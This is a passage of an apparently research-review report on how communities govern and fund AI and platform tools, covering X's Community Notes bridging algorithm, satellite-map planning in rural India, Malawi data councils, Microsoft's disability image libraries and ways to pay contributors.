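Some marginalised users think poorly of platforms' appeals processes. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (2024), based on interviews with people who had lost Instagram and TikTok accounts, found that trans users and sex workers in particular struggled to get them back. An independent body may do better for users. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, frequently overturns platforms' decisions, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* (2025).

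In all these cases, an individual complains about a decision by moderators or a company. If the valley families and the labourers' descendants wanted a ruling on the disputed cassette, they would need a body that both accepted, with rules for weighing one community's testimony against another's. These studies offer some sensible procedures for that body, such as keeping whoever made the original decision out of the appeal, but no example of one in operation.

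### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging ranks content higher when people who usually disagree approve of it. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or explain a post, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note publicly only if raters from different sides support it. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's, according to the paper *Community Notes* (2025).

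X publishes its algorithm. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the core formula, which in words is:

predicted rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term accounts for people who are generous or harsh with every note. Raters are not asked about their politics. The software finds the viewpoint numbers that best reproduce the ratings, so people who rate notes alike get similar numbers. When a rater's and a note's viewpoint numbers are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, and the model attributes that part of the rating to shared opinion. The note term is the remaining approval, which X uses to decide whether to display the note.

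Suppose the average is 0.4 and there are two groups of raters, with viewpoints of −1 and +1. Leave out the rater terms, and also the penalties by which the software holds down large values. If the +1 group rates a note 1 and the −1 group rates it 0, then:

- 0.4 + note term + note's viewpoint = 1
- 0.4 + note term − note's viewpoint = 0

Adding the two equations cancels the viewpoint and leaves 0.8 + 2 × note term = 1, so the note term is 0.1 and the note's viewpoint is 0.5. If both groups rate the note 1, the note term is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0.

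| Average rating from the −1 group | Average rating from the +1 group | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The core model's threshold for displaying a note is a note term of 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) and Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* both use this figure. The note with unanimous support would pass, but the one with support from a single group would not.

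X has added to the core model. Andreou and Sirivianos describe extra models for particular topics and groups, and a rule that a note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In November 2025 X announced a trial of a new way to combine scores, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). The basic test is therefore a note term of 0.40, but a note that reaches it can still fail another test.

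### How a true note stays hidden

Suppose a city posts that its homeless shelters turn nobody away. Trans residents add an accurate note linking to an official inspection, which found that two shelters had refused trans women. Trans raters and their supporters, at +1, find the note helpful, while raters at −1 dislike it and rate it 0. Its note term is 0.1, so X doesn't show the note.

In the simplified model, ten thousand more supporters would make no difference, because only the average rating on each side counts. The note would need an average rating of 0.6 from the −1 group, which it would get if, for example, 60% of that group called it helpful. The formula does not measure truth, so a rater who thinks the inspection is a forgery has the same effect as one who believes it but does not want to read about it.

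A minority is worse off when the main disagreement doesn't separate it from other raters. Suppose a note about wheelchair access makes sense only to disabled people, who are 5% of the raters on each side. If they rate it 1 and everyone else rates it 0, both sides average 0.05 and the note term is −0.35. According to Bertani and colleagues, the model counts any note at or below −0.08 as "not helpful", so this note would be rated that way.

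Andreou and Sirivianos found signs that people who rate X's Community Notes disagree along more than one line. They refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one, which cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by about 6%. They interpret the main line of disagreement as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

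The hidden notes are not necessarily good. The researchers did not check whether they were true, and people who distrust institutions include vaccine sceptics as well as people whom officials have mistreated. The researchers also point out that adding the second number would not by itself get these notes published, because their note terms would still be low. It would only let X see that one group found them helpful.

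A small community may also have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos counted only 1,921 notes in Greek script, with a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of notes overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting more raters, and warn that a lower threshold for small languages would make it easier for a coordinated group to take over.

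The rules for contributors could also discourage dissent. New volunteers earn the right to write notes by rating existing ones in line with the eventual outcome, so someone who keeps supporting notes that fail will find it harder to qualify.

### The case for bridging

The strongest argument for bridging is that, without it, a majority could use notes to attack a minority. Suppose hostile users write a note under a trans woman's post insisting that she is a man, and 90% of raters call it helpful. X would have displayed this note under the majority rule it used until February 2022, which required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Under bridging, if the remaining 10% are on the other side and reject the note, its note term is 0.1 and it stays hidden. The same arithmetic hides the note about the shelters. A minority that mostly fears majority attacks may accept that trade-off, but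 one that needs to correct official falsehoods may not.

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers says the team wanted notes on polarising subjects, such as COVID, that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". A note that only one side trusts might do little to persuade the other side.

Bertani and colleagues provide the main recent evidence on how contributors responded to the change. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before it and the seven months after. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, and a measure of how cleanly their ratings of each other's notes split them into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The pattern held for people who took part in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain it.

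However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, and fewer notes received a verdict under the new algorithm. Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of the later notes a higher average score than the earlier ones, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. The study had no control group, and the programme was growing at the time. It supports the claim that bridging weakened partisan sorting among English-speaking volunteers, but it did not examine whether minorities got a better hearing.

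ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished, and that helpful notes typically appeared more than 15 hours after the post. Organised groups can also interfere with ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as unhelpful. The note lost its published status about a day later, which suggests but does not prove that the campaign worked.

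R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18% of AI-written notes reached display between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for notes by people. By May 2026, AI was writing over half of newly published notes, according to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. AI writers seem good at finding facts and wording that different sides accept, and people still do the rating. AI writers could help a small group that lacks time to write. But if they learn mainly from what gets published, they are unlikely to write notes like the one about the shelters.

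A different selection rule could bring back some of the lost notes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a short list of statements from a large debate and develops one that guarantees proportional representation. In a chatbot that fetches ten passages, such a rule might reserve one place for a view that a tenth of the community holds. It would protect unpopular knowledge better than bridging does, but it would also give a place to a hostile tenth. A platform could reasonably use proportional selection for testimony and keep bridging for labels on other people's posts, where a bad choice does more harm.

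### Bargaining over a shared tool

There is very little evidence of communities bargaining directly over shared retrieval tools. None of the studies of blocking, appeals or bridging follows two communities as they negotiate over a document collection, an index or a search engine's default ranking. Editors discussed disputed labels in Wikibench, but they all belonged to one community, Wikipedia.

The closest case involves Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how researchers looked for statements that both sides could support. In one method, they kept a statement if enough people in every group agreed with it. They also used the Community Notes model, because a statement can have support in every group they defined and still divide people in some other way.

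This work suggests that software can help groups in a bitter conflict find common ground. But these participants were already committed to peace, and they were only choosing statements. Agreeing that "both peoples deserve safety" is easier than agreeing which account of 1948 a school chatbot should give first. A shared tool can also cause a new dispute each time somebody adds a document.

The gap may exist partly because such bargaining seldom happens. *Modular Politics* (2020) concluded from earlier research that sophisticated democratic governance is possible in online communities but difficult and rare, and that the available tools mostly leave people to improvise. Bluesky reduces the need for bargaining by letting each user choose feeds, labelers and blocklists.

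A useful trial could be fairly small. Two communities with a real disagreement could run one collection together for a year, with funding for both. Researchers could record what each side proposed, conceded and refused, and how often either threatened to withdraw its contributions. The most informative result would be whether the weaker group still wanted to share the collection at the end.

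## Field studies of money, skills and infrastructure

A shared collection would cost money to run for a year even if the two communities got on well, as would any other community-built tool. The valley families could upload their cassettes today, but to make the recordings usable by a chatbot, they would also need most of the following.

| Need | What the valley families would use it for |
|---|---|
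| Money | Servers, bus fares to meetings, and repairs after the first grant ends |
| Time | Weeks of transcribing by people who also have jobs and children |
| Skills | Preparing the recordings and noticing when the chatbot gets them wrong |
| Connectivity | A signal and a data allowance for members who want to listen |
| Computing | A machine or paid service that can transcribe their dialect |
| Legal standing | Someone who can sign contracts, hold rights in the recordings and pursue misuse |
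| Intermediaries | An archivist, charity or trained neighbour who can deal with engineers and officials |

Researchers have followed a few projects closely enough to see which of these ran short and who supplied them.

### Planning wells with satellite maps

In rural India, villagers can ask their councils for wells, farm ponds and small dams. At the time of the study described here, most of the money came from a national jobs scheme under the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act. Staff of civil society groups say that powerful families often dominate the meetings that decide what to ask for.

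Commons Connect is an app for preparing these requests. It is part of CoRE Stack, an open-source platform launched in 2023 by the CommonsTech Foundation, a non-profit at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. The foundation's data scientists first use machine learning on satellite and environmental data to map water bodies and crops and track changes such as falling rainfall. A landscape steward, usually a young person from the area, then takes the maps from settlement to settlement. Residents add what satellites cannot detect, such as which wells need repair, who may draw water from them, and the caste and livelihood of nearby households.

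The residents then agree on a list of proposals. The steward enters the list into the app, which generates a Detailed Project Report for the village council. The report then goes for approval to the panchayat, the local governing body for a group of villages.

*Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) studied the pilots. The researchers observed work at two sites in Gujarat in April 2025 and held seven focus groups in Jharkhand, Rajasthan and Odisha that November. They also conducted 11 interviews, and heard from 58 people in all: 25 villagers, 18 stewards, eight staff of partner organisations and seven foundation staff. The foundation introduced them to its partners, who arranged the visits and translated in three of the focus groups. People with a stake in the app's success therefore influenced whom the researchers met and, where they translated,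 how the researchers understood what was said.

### Five kinds of inequity

The study uses Heeks's 2022 framework of adverse digital incorporation, the idea that a digital system can harm people by including them on bad terms as well as by leaving them out. A ride-hailing driver, for instance, is included in an app that sets his pay and can remove him. Heeks named five causes of bad terms, and Ganapathy and colleagues asked whether a project could reverse each of them.

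| Inequity | Meaning | What happened with Commons Connect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One group controls how the system works | Staff began with the uneven spending between villages, and residents added to the maps |
| Resource | People with less money, knowledge or connections gain less | Partner organisations trained stewards to read data and write reports |
| Institutional | Laws and unwritten rules favour some groups | Stewards went to each settlement instead of relying on one central meeting |
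| Relational | One group depends heavily on another | Stewards still needed staff to interpret the data |
| Historical | Past exclusion shapes what people can do now | Staff treated caste and past exclusion as part of the planning problem |

The most persuasive examples concern wells. A satellite map can show how many wells a village has, but not who uses them. One steward described a comparison in which families from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories for groups with a long history of exclusion, had two wells, while families from a less excluded category had ten. With those numbers, residents could discuss where the next well should go. A villager added that many people own only three or four bighas of land (roughly one to four acres) and depend on shared wells, so the map also had to distinguish shared wells from private ones.

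Distance also affected who came to meetings. A partner's staff member said that some families from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes lived 2.5 kilometres from the centre of their ward and did not attend. The app gave the stewards a reason to take the discussion to these families, though doing so did not require machine learning.

Training took more effort than handing out the app. According to another staff member, stewards could follow a fall in rainfall from 1,600 to 1,000 as a row of numbers, but not as a graph. Staff had to help them interpret the data and connect it to local conditions, and told them not to trust the app without checking. One steward estimated that the maps differed from conditions on the ground by 10% to 20%, and said that in such cases they accepted the villagers' account. This is a sensible rule, but it requires someone to have time to check in person.

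The foundation hoped that a digital record of each settlement's demands would help villagers hold officials to account. But in November 2025 the app produced its Detailed Project Report only in English, although people could use the app in Hindi, Gujarati and Kannada. Many villagers would have been unable to check the claims the report made on their behalf. Ganapathy and colleagues warn that the app could make stewards more dependent on staff, at least at first, and that villagers might end up mainly supplying data.

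### Did the villages get their wells?

CoRE Stack (2025) reported more than 180 demands from 20 villages. By May 2026, more than 500 volunteers were working across nine states, according to CoRE Stack's *Join the 9th Community of Practice Session* (2026). Commons Connect could also send plans to Yuktdhara, a government planning portal, which should make the plans harder for officials to overlook.

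These figures show that people are using the app, but Ganapathy and colleagues did not measure how many demands became wells and ponds, or which castes benefited. They say their findings are not conclusive evidence of equity, which depends on whether resources actually move to marginalised groups.

Ganapathy and colleagues also concede that they heard little from the most marginalised villagers. Stewards often have more education and better access to officials than their neighbours. Staff and stewards were present at all three focus groups that included villagers, so someone who thought the steward had favoured his own relatives would have been unlikely to say so there. Ownership of villagers' data did not come up as a central concern, although the app records caste and income. They expect it to need more attention as the project grows.

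### The cost of meetings in Malawi

Marine Collins Ragnet and Katerina Siira of New York University lead a project to let rural Malawians report floods or violence by voice in Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao. According to NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons*, the recordings would also help train speech software, and local communities would control how they are used. Community councils are supposed to oversee the data, changes to the model and decisions about where to deploy it.

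*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay by the project team on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that this oversight is expensive because travel, translation and payments to participants in Malawi exceed typical AI development budgets. It gives no amounts. The only figure NYU provides is a $100,000 award for the pilot from the Open Data Policy Lab, a collaboration between Microsoft and The GovLab.

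Suppose a 20-member council meets monthly, and each meeting costs $20 per member for bus fare, a meal, payment and a share of an interpreter. One council would cost $4,800 a year. Ten would cost $48,000, nearly half the award, before any software was written. The real costs could be higher or lower, and a published budget would be very useful to other projects.

The essay argues that funders should treat such meetings as a running cost, because a system can work well for two years and then collapse when the money for governance runs out. It also concedes that councils are slow and emergencies need quick decisions. A council could partly address this by agreeing in advance, for instance, that staff may send out a flood warning at once but must ask before sharing recordings with another organisation. Such an agreement might be hard to enforce, since most jurisdictions have no clear law on whether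 a community can own data. These are early lessons from people running the experiment, and the councils have not yet shown that they can stop something the team wants to do.

### What people in Ocean View asked for

The apartheid government set up Ocean View, near Cape Town, in 1968 for people it had forced out of nearby areas. *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three full-day workshops held there between October 2024 and February 2025. It was written by university researchers and leaders of Art Vibrations, a local youth organisation. The 24 people at the first workshop included teachers, musicians and people who grew food at home. All of them had a connection to the organising groups, so they were not a cross-section of the township.

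Attendance fell to 18 and then to 12, mainly because of caring duties and irregular work. The researchers paid people to attend, but paid participants could still lack childcare or have their shifts changed. Each workshop lasted six or seven hours. A governing council that met as often would probably lose people for the same reasons.

Participants wanted help with everyday problems. One group sketched a home alarm with a fingerprint lock, and another sketched a system to clean dishwater for use on crops. A third designed a teaching and job-search app that would work without an internet connection, speak the local Afrikaaps and print out its advice. In the last workshop, two groups planned services for the whole township. One service, AlvinBot, would hold free information, offline lessons and a tool for writing CVs. The other, Dinges, would translate between languages, help people deal with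 the government, and give directions in settlements that existing maps leave out.

Cost came up repeatedly. One man asked whether to put "R50 [about $3] towards the robot or R50 towards bread". Another said people there could not afford a computer or even bread every day. A free chatbot doesn't solve this, since people still need a suitable phone and enough data.

Nobody built AlvinBot or Dinges as a working service. The results were mostly drawings and mock-ups, including an exercise robot played by an artist standing behind a frame. Participants asked questions of an Afrikaaps chatbot made by one of the artists, but the researchers present that as a speculative design too. They say that existing AI could provide many of the requested features, but that a lack of money and digital skills prevents access to them. They plan to develop an Afrikaaps language model, which first requires collecting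 enough data in the language ethically.

Some of the requests may not need AI. A CV template and downloaded lessons could be stored on a cheap computer in a hall, and the same partners are already developing a radio station that people will hear over a community wireless network. Oluwatuyi and colleagues admit that they made AI the focus from the start, and recommend leaving later workshops more open. The study is good evidence of what these participants lacked and wanted, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen AI to provide it.

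### Microsoft's community libraries

Microsoft, by contrast, supplied the money and the engineers itself. Its Community Library Creator helps disability organisations collect photographs that show how they want AI image generators to portray them. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes its first use by Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, the Short Stature Society of Kenya, and LPA, an American organisation for people with dwarfism. Microsoft gave each organisation financial support under a contract, and in return a project lead from each worked three days a week for three months, or about 39 days.

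The leads first chose about ten good pictures and explained their choices. They settled on themes such as work or education, consulted members, and gathered about 400 photographs with descriptions. Then they rated some 300 AI-generated images from 1 to 5. One lead marked down a picture of a short teacher at a blackboard partly because people fall off the kind of stepping stool she was using.

The organisations made many of the decisions that matter to their members. They chose their own terms, with the Kenyan group using "people of short stature" and the American one "people with dwarfism". They also set their own rules on consent. The Kenyan blind organisation excluded photographs showing strangers, and the American lead avoided photographing children by asking adults for their childhood pictures.

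The projects differed in how widely they consulted. The Short Stature Society asked 57 of its more than 600 members. LPA asked board members and committee chairs, at most 23 of its more than 7,500 members. The Kilimanjaro lead held a workshop for 16 people from Nairobi, some of whom feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. He had assumed that visually impaired people did not farm, but on visits to the countryside he met many who did, and he added farming to the library. He might never have met them without a travel budget.

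Microsoft keeps control of the tool and the servers, and chooses which organisations may use it. It also set the format, including the number of photographs and a preference for evenly filled themes. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that this format steered how communities described themselves.

The terms for sharing are less clear. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* states that the organisation owns its library, decides whether to share it and can remove a person's images later. But in its contracts with the first three organisations, Microsoft asked them to publish the finished datasets openly. The company may have changed its terms since, or the first groups may have had a say mostly in the conditions of publication. Either way, removing images would not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

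*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same three organisations wrote those conditions. After a webinar on copyright and data, each adapted clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences, to set out who could use the pictures and for what. The organisations could bar particular industries or require respectful portrayal. Misuse is a real danger, since people have already used AI to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content.

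The organisations still worried about monitoring and enforcing the licences. A developer who trains a model on the Short Stature Society's 400 photographs mixed with millions of others is unlikely to be caught. If the society did find out, it would probably need a lawyer in another country to enforce the licence, and it would have to find the money itself.

### Has anyone tested the libraries?

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) is the main technical test. The researchers trained a model for each organisation to predict how its lead would rate a new image. The models' scores matched the leads' ratings significantly better than standard automatic measures did. But the model for one organisation was unreliable because its lead was a few days' work short of supplying all 300 ratings.

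One person in each organisation gave the ratings. The researchers defend this by saying that the leads had first built consensus among members, which is more convincing where a lead consulted 57 people than where she asked only board members and committee chairs. The researchers also removed images of deformed bodies to spare the leads distress, so nobody has shown that the models can detect the worst pictures.

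Microsoft researchers took part in all three studies. The organisations' leads co-authored Thieme and colleagues' paper, as did Bhaskar Mitra, one of the three researchers who proposed that communities should take over platforms. The participants were pleased with the work, and one called it a life-changing opportunity. But people who have spent three months on a project with its funder are not the best judges of its faults. The studies also do not show that a commercial image generator now portrays disabled people better. An outside team could check that by asking other community members to rate a generator's pictures before and after its developer used a library.

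Microsoft has since worked with partners other than advocacy groups. More than 60 people contributed to two datasets on limb loss that Ottobock, a maker of prosthetic limbs, helped to produce, according to Microsoft's *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly*. In *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*, Microsoft says that communities own and manage the libraries. But Ottobock has a commercial interest in pictures of people using prostheses, and some people with limb differences prefer not to wear one.

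### Who pays, and who can end the project

| Project | Who supplies the infrastructure | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Connect | The foundation supplies the app and maps, and partners train stewards | The foundation could stop updating the data, or officials could ignore the plans |
| Malawi voice reports | The university and its partners, with a $100,000 award | Funders, by not renewing, and the councils if they get the promised authority |
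| Ocean View | The university ran the workshops; a working service would need a new funder | Nobody yet, because no service is running |
| Community Library Creator | Microsoft | Microsoft could close the tool, while the organisations could keep their libraries |

Outsiders supplied most of the infrastructure in all four cases, and communities had more say over content than over whether the work continued. Blacksky, which combined donations, grants and fees, has more control over its future.

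Because the code for Commons Connect is open, another group could legally take it over if the foundation in Delhi closed, though it would need data scientists to keep the maps current. A finished photograph library is easier to maintain because it is a set of files. Microsoft's libraries might therefore remain usable after the company loses interest in them, whereas Malawi's reporting service would fail as soon as its funding stopped.

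Each project also depended on intermediaries. Petti, Claus and colleagues warn in *COACT*, a review of research on language technology, that projects often end up dealing with intermediaries instead of the people most affected. The stewards and project leads were useful because they could talk to both sides, but that skill also made them unlike many of the people they represented. A community could reduce the risk by rotating the role or by training two people from different settlements, which would roughly double the training cost.

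### What case studies can show about causes

A case study can show that something is possible and explain how an obstacle works. In Ocean View, the researchers knew why people had dropped out, so the falling attendance is direct evidence that caring duties and shift work keep people out. The case of the blind farmers shows how a consultation held in a city can miss part of a community.

Case studies provide much weaker evidence of how large an effect is and what produced it. Commons Connect introduced satellite maps, visits to outlying settlements, training and the support of an established organisation at the same time. If poorer families now speak up more, the visits alone might explain it. Ganapathy and colleagues themselves suspect that the AI's contribution is incremental, and that training and new habits of participation matter more.

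Every group in these studies had a university, a non-profit or a company behind it, so the studies can't show what happens to groups without such help. Researchers also rarely study projects that collapse in the first month. These four cases are therefore not evidence that the right partner is enough for a project to succeed.

As Commons Connect spreads to new villages, the organisers could choose at random which get the app at once, which get the same visits with paper maps, and which wait a year. Researchers could then count the wells that officials approved and built in each group, and ask who draws water from them. If paper maps did as well as the app, partner organisations could use them and spend the savings on training more stewards.

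## Paying for community work: records, models and disputes

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, invent a Vietnamese activist called Thuy, who works to preserve her country's culture. A technology company invites her and others to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects so that its image generator will portray them accurately. It pays them once, then puts the improved generator behind a paywall, so Thuy's neighbours have to pay to use it. The three researchers drew on their own experience of such projects.

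The story contains several complaints, and fixing one would not fix the others. The complaint about pay is that Thuy earns nothing from later uses of her work. Dalal and colleagues do not mention the size of her fee or argue that it was low. A generous single payment could easily be worth more to her than years of tiny royalties.

Ownership is separate from pay. The company controls the labels and the model, so Thuy cannot refuse a use she dislikes, however well it paid her. A community could also own its labels outright and earn nothing from them.

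The company could solve part of the access problem cheaply by giving Vietnamese users free subscriptions. People with poor connections, or with disabilities that the interface does not accommodate, would still struggle to use the generator.

The harms are the hardest problem to fix with money. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese life may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers, and other people could use accurate image generation for impersonation or sexual images. Dalal and colleagues therefore want participants to be free to reject a project. They cite queer researchers who found that voice-cloning software worked badly for gay speakers and chose not to improve it because better clones would make mockery and surveillance easier. Paying only for labels gives people a reason to agree to a project, so projects should also pay participants for the time they spend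 deciding.

### What people have received

Bluesky paid for some community moderation directly. In May 2024, according to its *Labeling Services Microgrants* (2024), it set aside $10,000 for outside labelers and offered $500 to each one it approved, enough for twenty grants. The first three recipients it named were XBlock, which labels screenshots from other platforms; News Detective, which checks facts; and Aegis, a volunteer team that moderates mainly for LGBTQIA+ and other marginalised users. By 2025 Bluesky had stopped taking applications.

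Labelers could also apply for $5,000 in Amazon cloud credits, but these pay for servers, not moderators. At $20 an hour, the $500 cash grant buys 25 hours of work. The grants were a reasonable way to help people start, but they were far too small to pay anyone to keep going. They could have gone to at most about one in fifteen of the 307 labelers active in April 2025.

World Wide Dishes, a collection of regional dishes and the customs around them, paid its contributors nothing. Its team wanted to pay them but had no money for it. Hall, Dalal and colleagues built the collection mostly during a month-long campaign in April 2024, which they describe in *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025). More than 170 people helped to describe 765 dishes from 106 countries. Two of the three researchers who invented Thuy worked on the project.

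Even with enough money, the team would have faced obstacles to paying contributors. It would have had to send small sums to people in dozens of countries, some of whom contributed anonymously. Where people could not get online, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an ambassador filled in the form for them. Many entries also drew on several people's knowledge, because contributors phoned their mothers and grandmothers to ask about ingredients or utensils. It is hard to say who should be paid for such an entry. The team also deleted pictures whose copyright it could not establish, and contributors might reasonably expect payment for the time they spent on them.

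Contributors who agreed to it got a public acknowledgement, and the organisers wrote academic papers about the project. That kind of credit helps a researcher more than it helps a grandmother who supplied a recipe. Nine of the paper's eleven authors are machine-learning researchers.

The ambassadors, who recruited contributors in their own countries, felt the lack of money most. Public appeals brought in few dishes, so they turned to friends and relatives. Some became selective about whom they approached because they were asking people close to them to work for nothing. A future project with a small budget could start by paying the ambassadors, who are few and easy to find, and giving each a sum to spend on local contributors.

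Commercial sales of data have involved far more money, though little of it has visibly reached the people who produced the material. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collected 73 publicly reported deals. Fifteen had a disclosed price but no disclosed sharing with the people behind the data, and these were worth at least $677.3 million in total. Six others mentioned sharing, but only one came with a figure, $2,500.

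Outsiders don't know what the other five sharing deals paid. Many of the 73 deals involved news publishers, which had presumably already paid most of their writers wages or fees. The case is much clearer for Reddit, whose data licences Jia and colleagues valued at $203 million by early 2024, with nothing going to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated that Reddit's volunteer moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour. The estimate predates Reddit's sale of data to AI companies. Jia and colleagues report that Google alone pays Reddit $60 million a year, about 18 times the estimate. Google is paying mainly for the posts, but they would be worth less if moderators hadn't removed the spam.

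### Who gets the money at Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace for datasets, grew partly out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which more than half a million people recorded speech for anyone to use. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that, as generative AI spread, communities that had contributed freely began to ask who benefited. Some still wanted their data open to all, while others wanted control or payment.

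The marketplace opened in November 2025. By May 2026 more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets there, in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), which has committed up to $10 million to the venture. An uploader can give a dataset away, restrict who may use it or set a price. The uploader keeps the whole price, and the buyer pays the marketplace a further 5% on top.

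Paid datasets went on sale on 30 July 2026. Sellers must be verified organisations. Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company that joined the launch, names the other early sellers as TAUS, Karya, Spotlite, ContentX Labs and YUX Design. Pangeanic was still preparing its first listings the next day. Neither its account nor a September interview with the marketplace's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, includes sales figures.

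*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes the new feature as allowing communities to get paid for their data. Communities that run a verified organisation can be paid this way, but otherwise the money goes to whoever uploaded the dataset, possibly a company that collected the recordings years ago.

The marketplace's rules do little to pass the money on to contributors. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) requires uploaders to guarantee that they treated contributors fairly and respectfully, but not that they will share the fees with them. Those terms date from November 2025, before payments began, and Mozilla may have tightened them since. In the interview, *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), Lewis-Jong said that a suspiciously cheap dataset usually means "somebody upstream went unpaid or underpaid",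 and that the collective had turned down work that would break its rules on paying data workers.

The founder sees the problem, and individual sellers may treat their contributors well, but there is no public record of money from a sale reaching a speaker or photographer. The marketplace could create one by requiring sellers to state on each paid listing what contributors have already received and what share of future sales they will get. Buyers who care about fair pay could then compare sellers.

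Selling also brings duties that a small community might not expect. Uploaders must enforce their own licences and, under the same terms, cover Mozilla's costs in disputes between them and their buyers. A single lawyer's letter could cost a language association everything it earned from selling one dataset.

### Two sums

The prices and times in these examples are invented, to show roughly how far money goes.

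Suppose 1,000 speakers of a minority language make recordings, and their association sells a licence for $10,000. The buyer pays $10,500, of which $500 goes to the marketplace. Each speaker's equal share is $10, before deductions for the association's treasurer and bank transfers. That works out to $10 an hour for someone who recorded for one hour and $1 an hour for someone who recorded for ten. Twenty such sales would bring each speaker $200.

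The association might do better to keep the money together. At $20 an hour, $10,000 would pay a transcriber for 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. But some speakers might need the $10, and others might not care about transcription, so members should agree on how to divide the money before they record anything.

The second example is moderation. Suppose a community wants a person to look at each of 100,000 photos and videos a month, roughly the number Blacksky's members upload, and each one takes ten seconds to check.

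- 100,000 × 10 seconds = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 278 hours
- 278 hours × $20 = about $5,600 a month, or $67,000 a year

The estimate is based on ten seconds per item, which is more than enough for a holiday photo but far too little for a video or a disputed joke. It also leaves out second opinions, appeals, training, breaks and payroll administration. Having two people check every item would double the cost.

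Bluesky's entire grant fund would cover less than two months of this. Each member of a fifteen-person volunteer team would have to give 18 to 19 hours a month on top of their job. Split among 1,000 paying members, the cost would be $5.60 each a month, which only some communities could afford.

If software cleared 95% of the items and people spent a minute checking each of the remaining 5,000, the wage bill would fall to about $1,700 a month. The community would then depend on the software not to miss much, and would still need to pay someone to check a sample of the items it cleared.

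### Ways to pay

| Model | Who pays | What the payment depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages or session fees | The company or project | Time worked | Gives workers no say over later uses |
| Grants | A funder or platform | A successful application | Ends, often before the work does |
| Licence fees | Buyers of data | Sales | Reach the uploader, and may be tiny per person |
| Member funding | The community | What members can spare | Raises least where people are poorest |
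| Shared ownership | The jointly owned venture | Profit | Pays nothing until there is a profit |
| Participation credits | An organisation that adopts the scheme | Recorded use of a contribution | The organisation sets the rate |

Wages protect workers best, because they are paid whether or not anybody buys the result. Microsoft used this model when it paid disability organisations to release a project lead for three days a week. Thuy's single fee is a weaker version of this model. Wages suit jobs with clear hours, such as transcription or reviewing reports, better than they suit contributing a recipe somebody has known all her life.

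Grants can pay for work that has no market, including most moderation. They tend to go to people who can write applications in the funder's language, and they suit a launch better than a service that must run every day.

Member funding keeps control inside the community, since no outside funder can withdraw the money. It can also move money from better-off members to others, as the prize pool on the Hula language platform Vavanagi does. But a community with no better-off members has little to redistribute. Blacksky recorded about $1,200 in donations for one month in early 2025, which would have paid for about 60 hours of moderation at $20 an hour.

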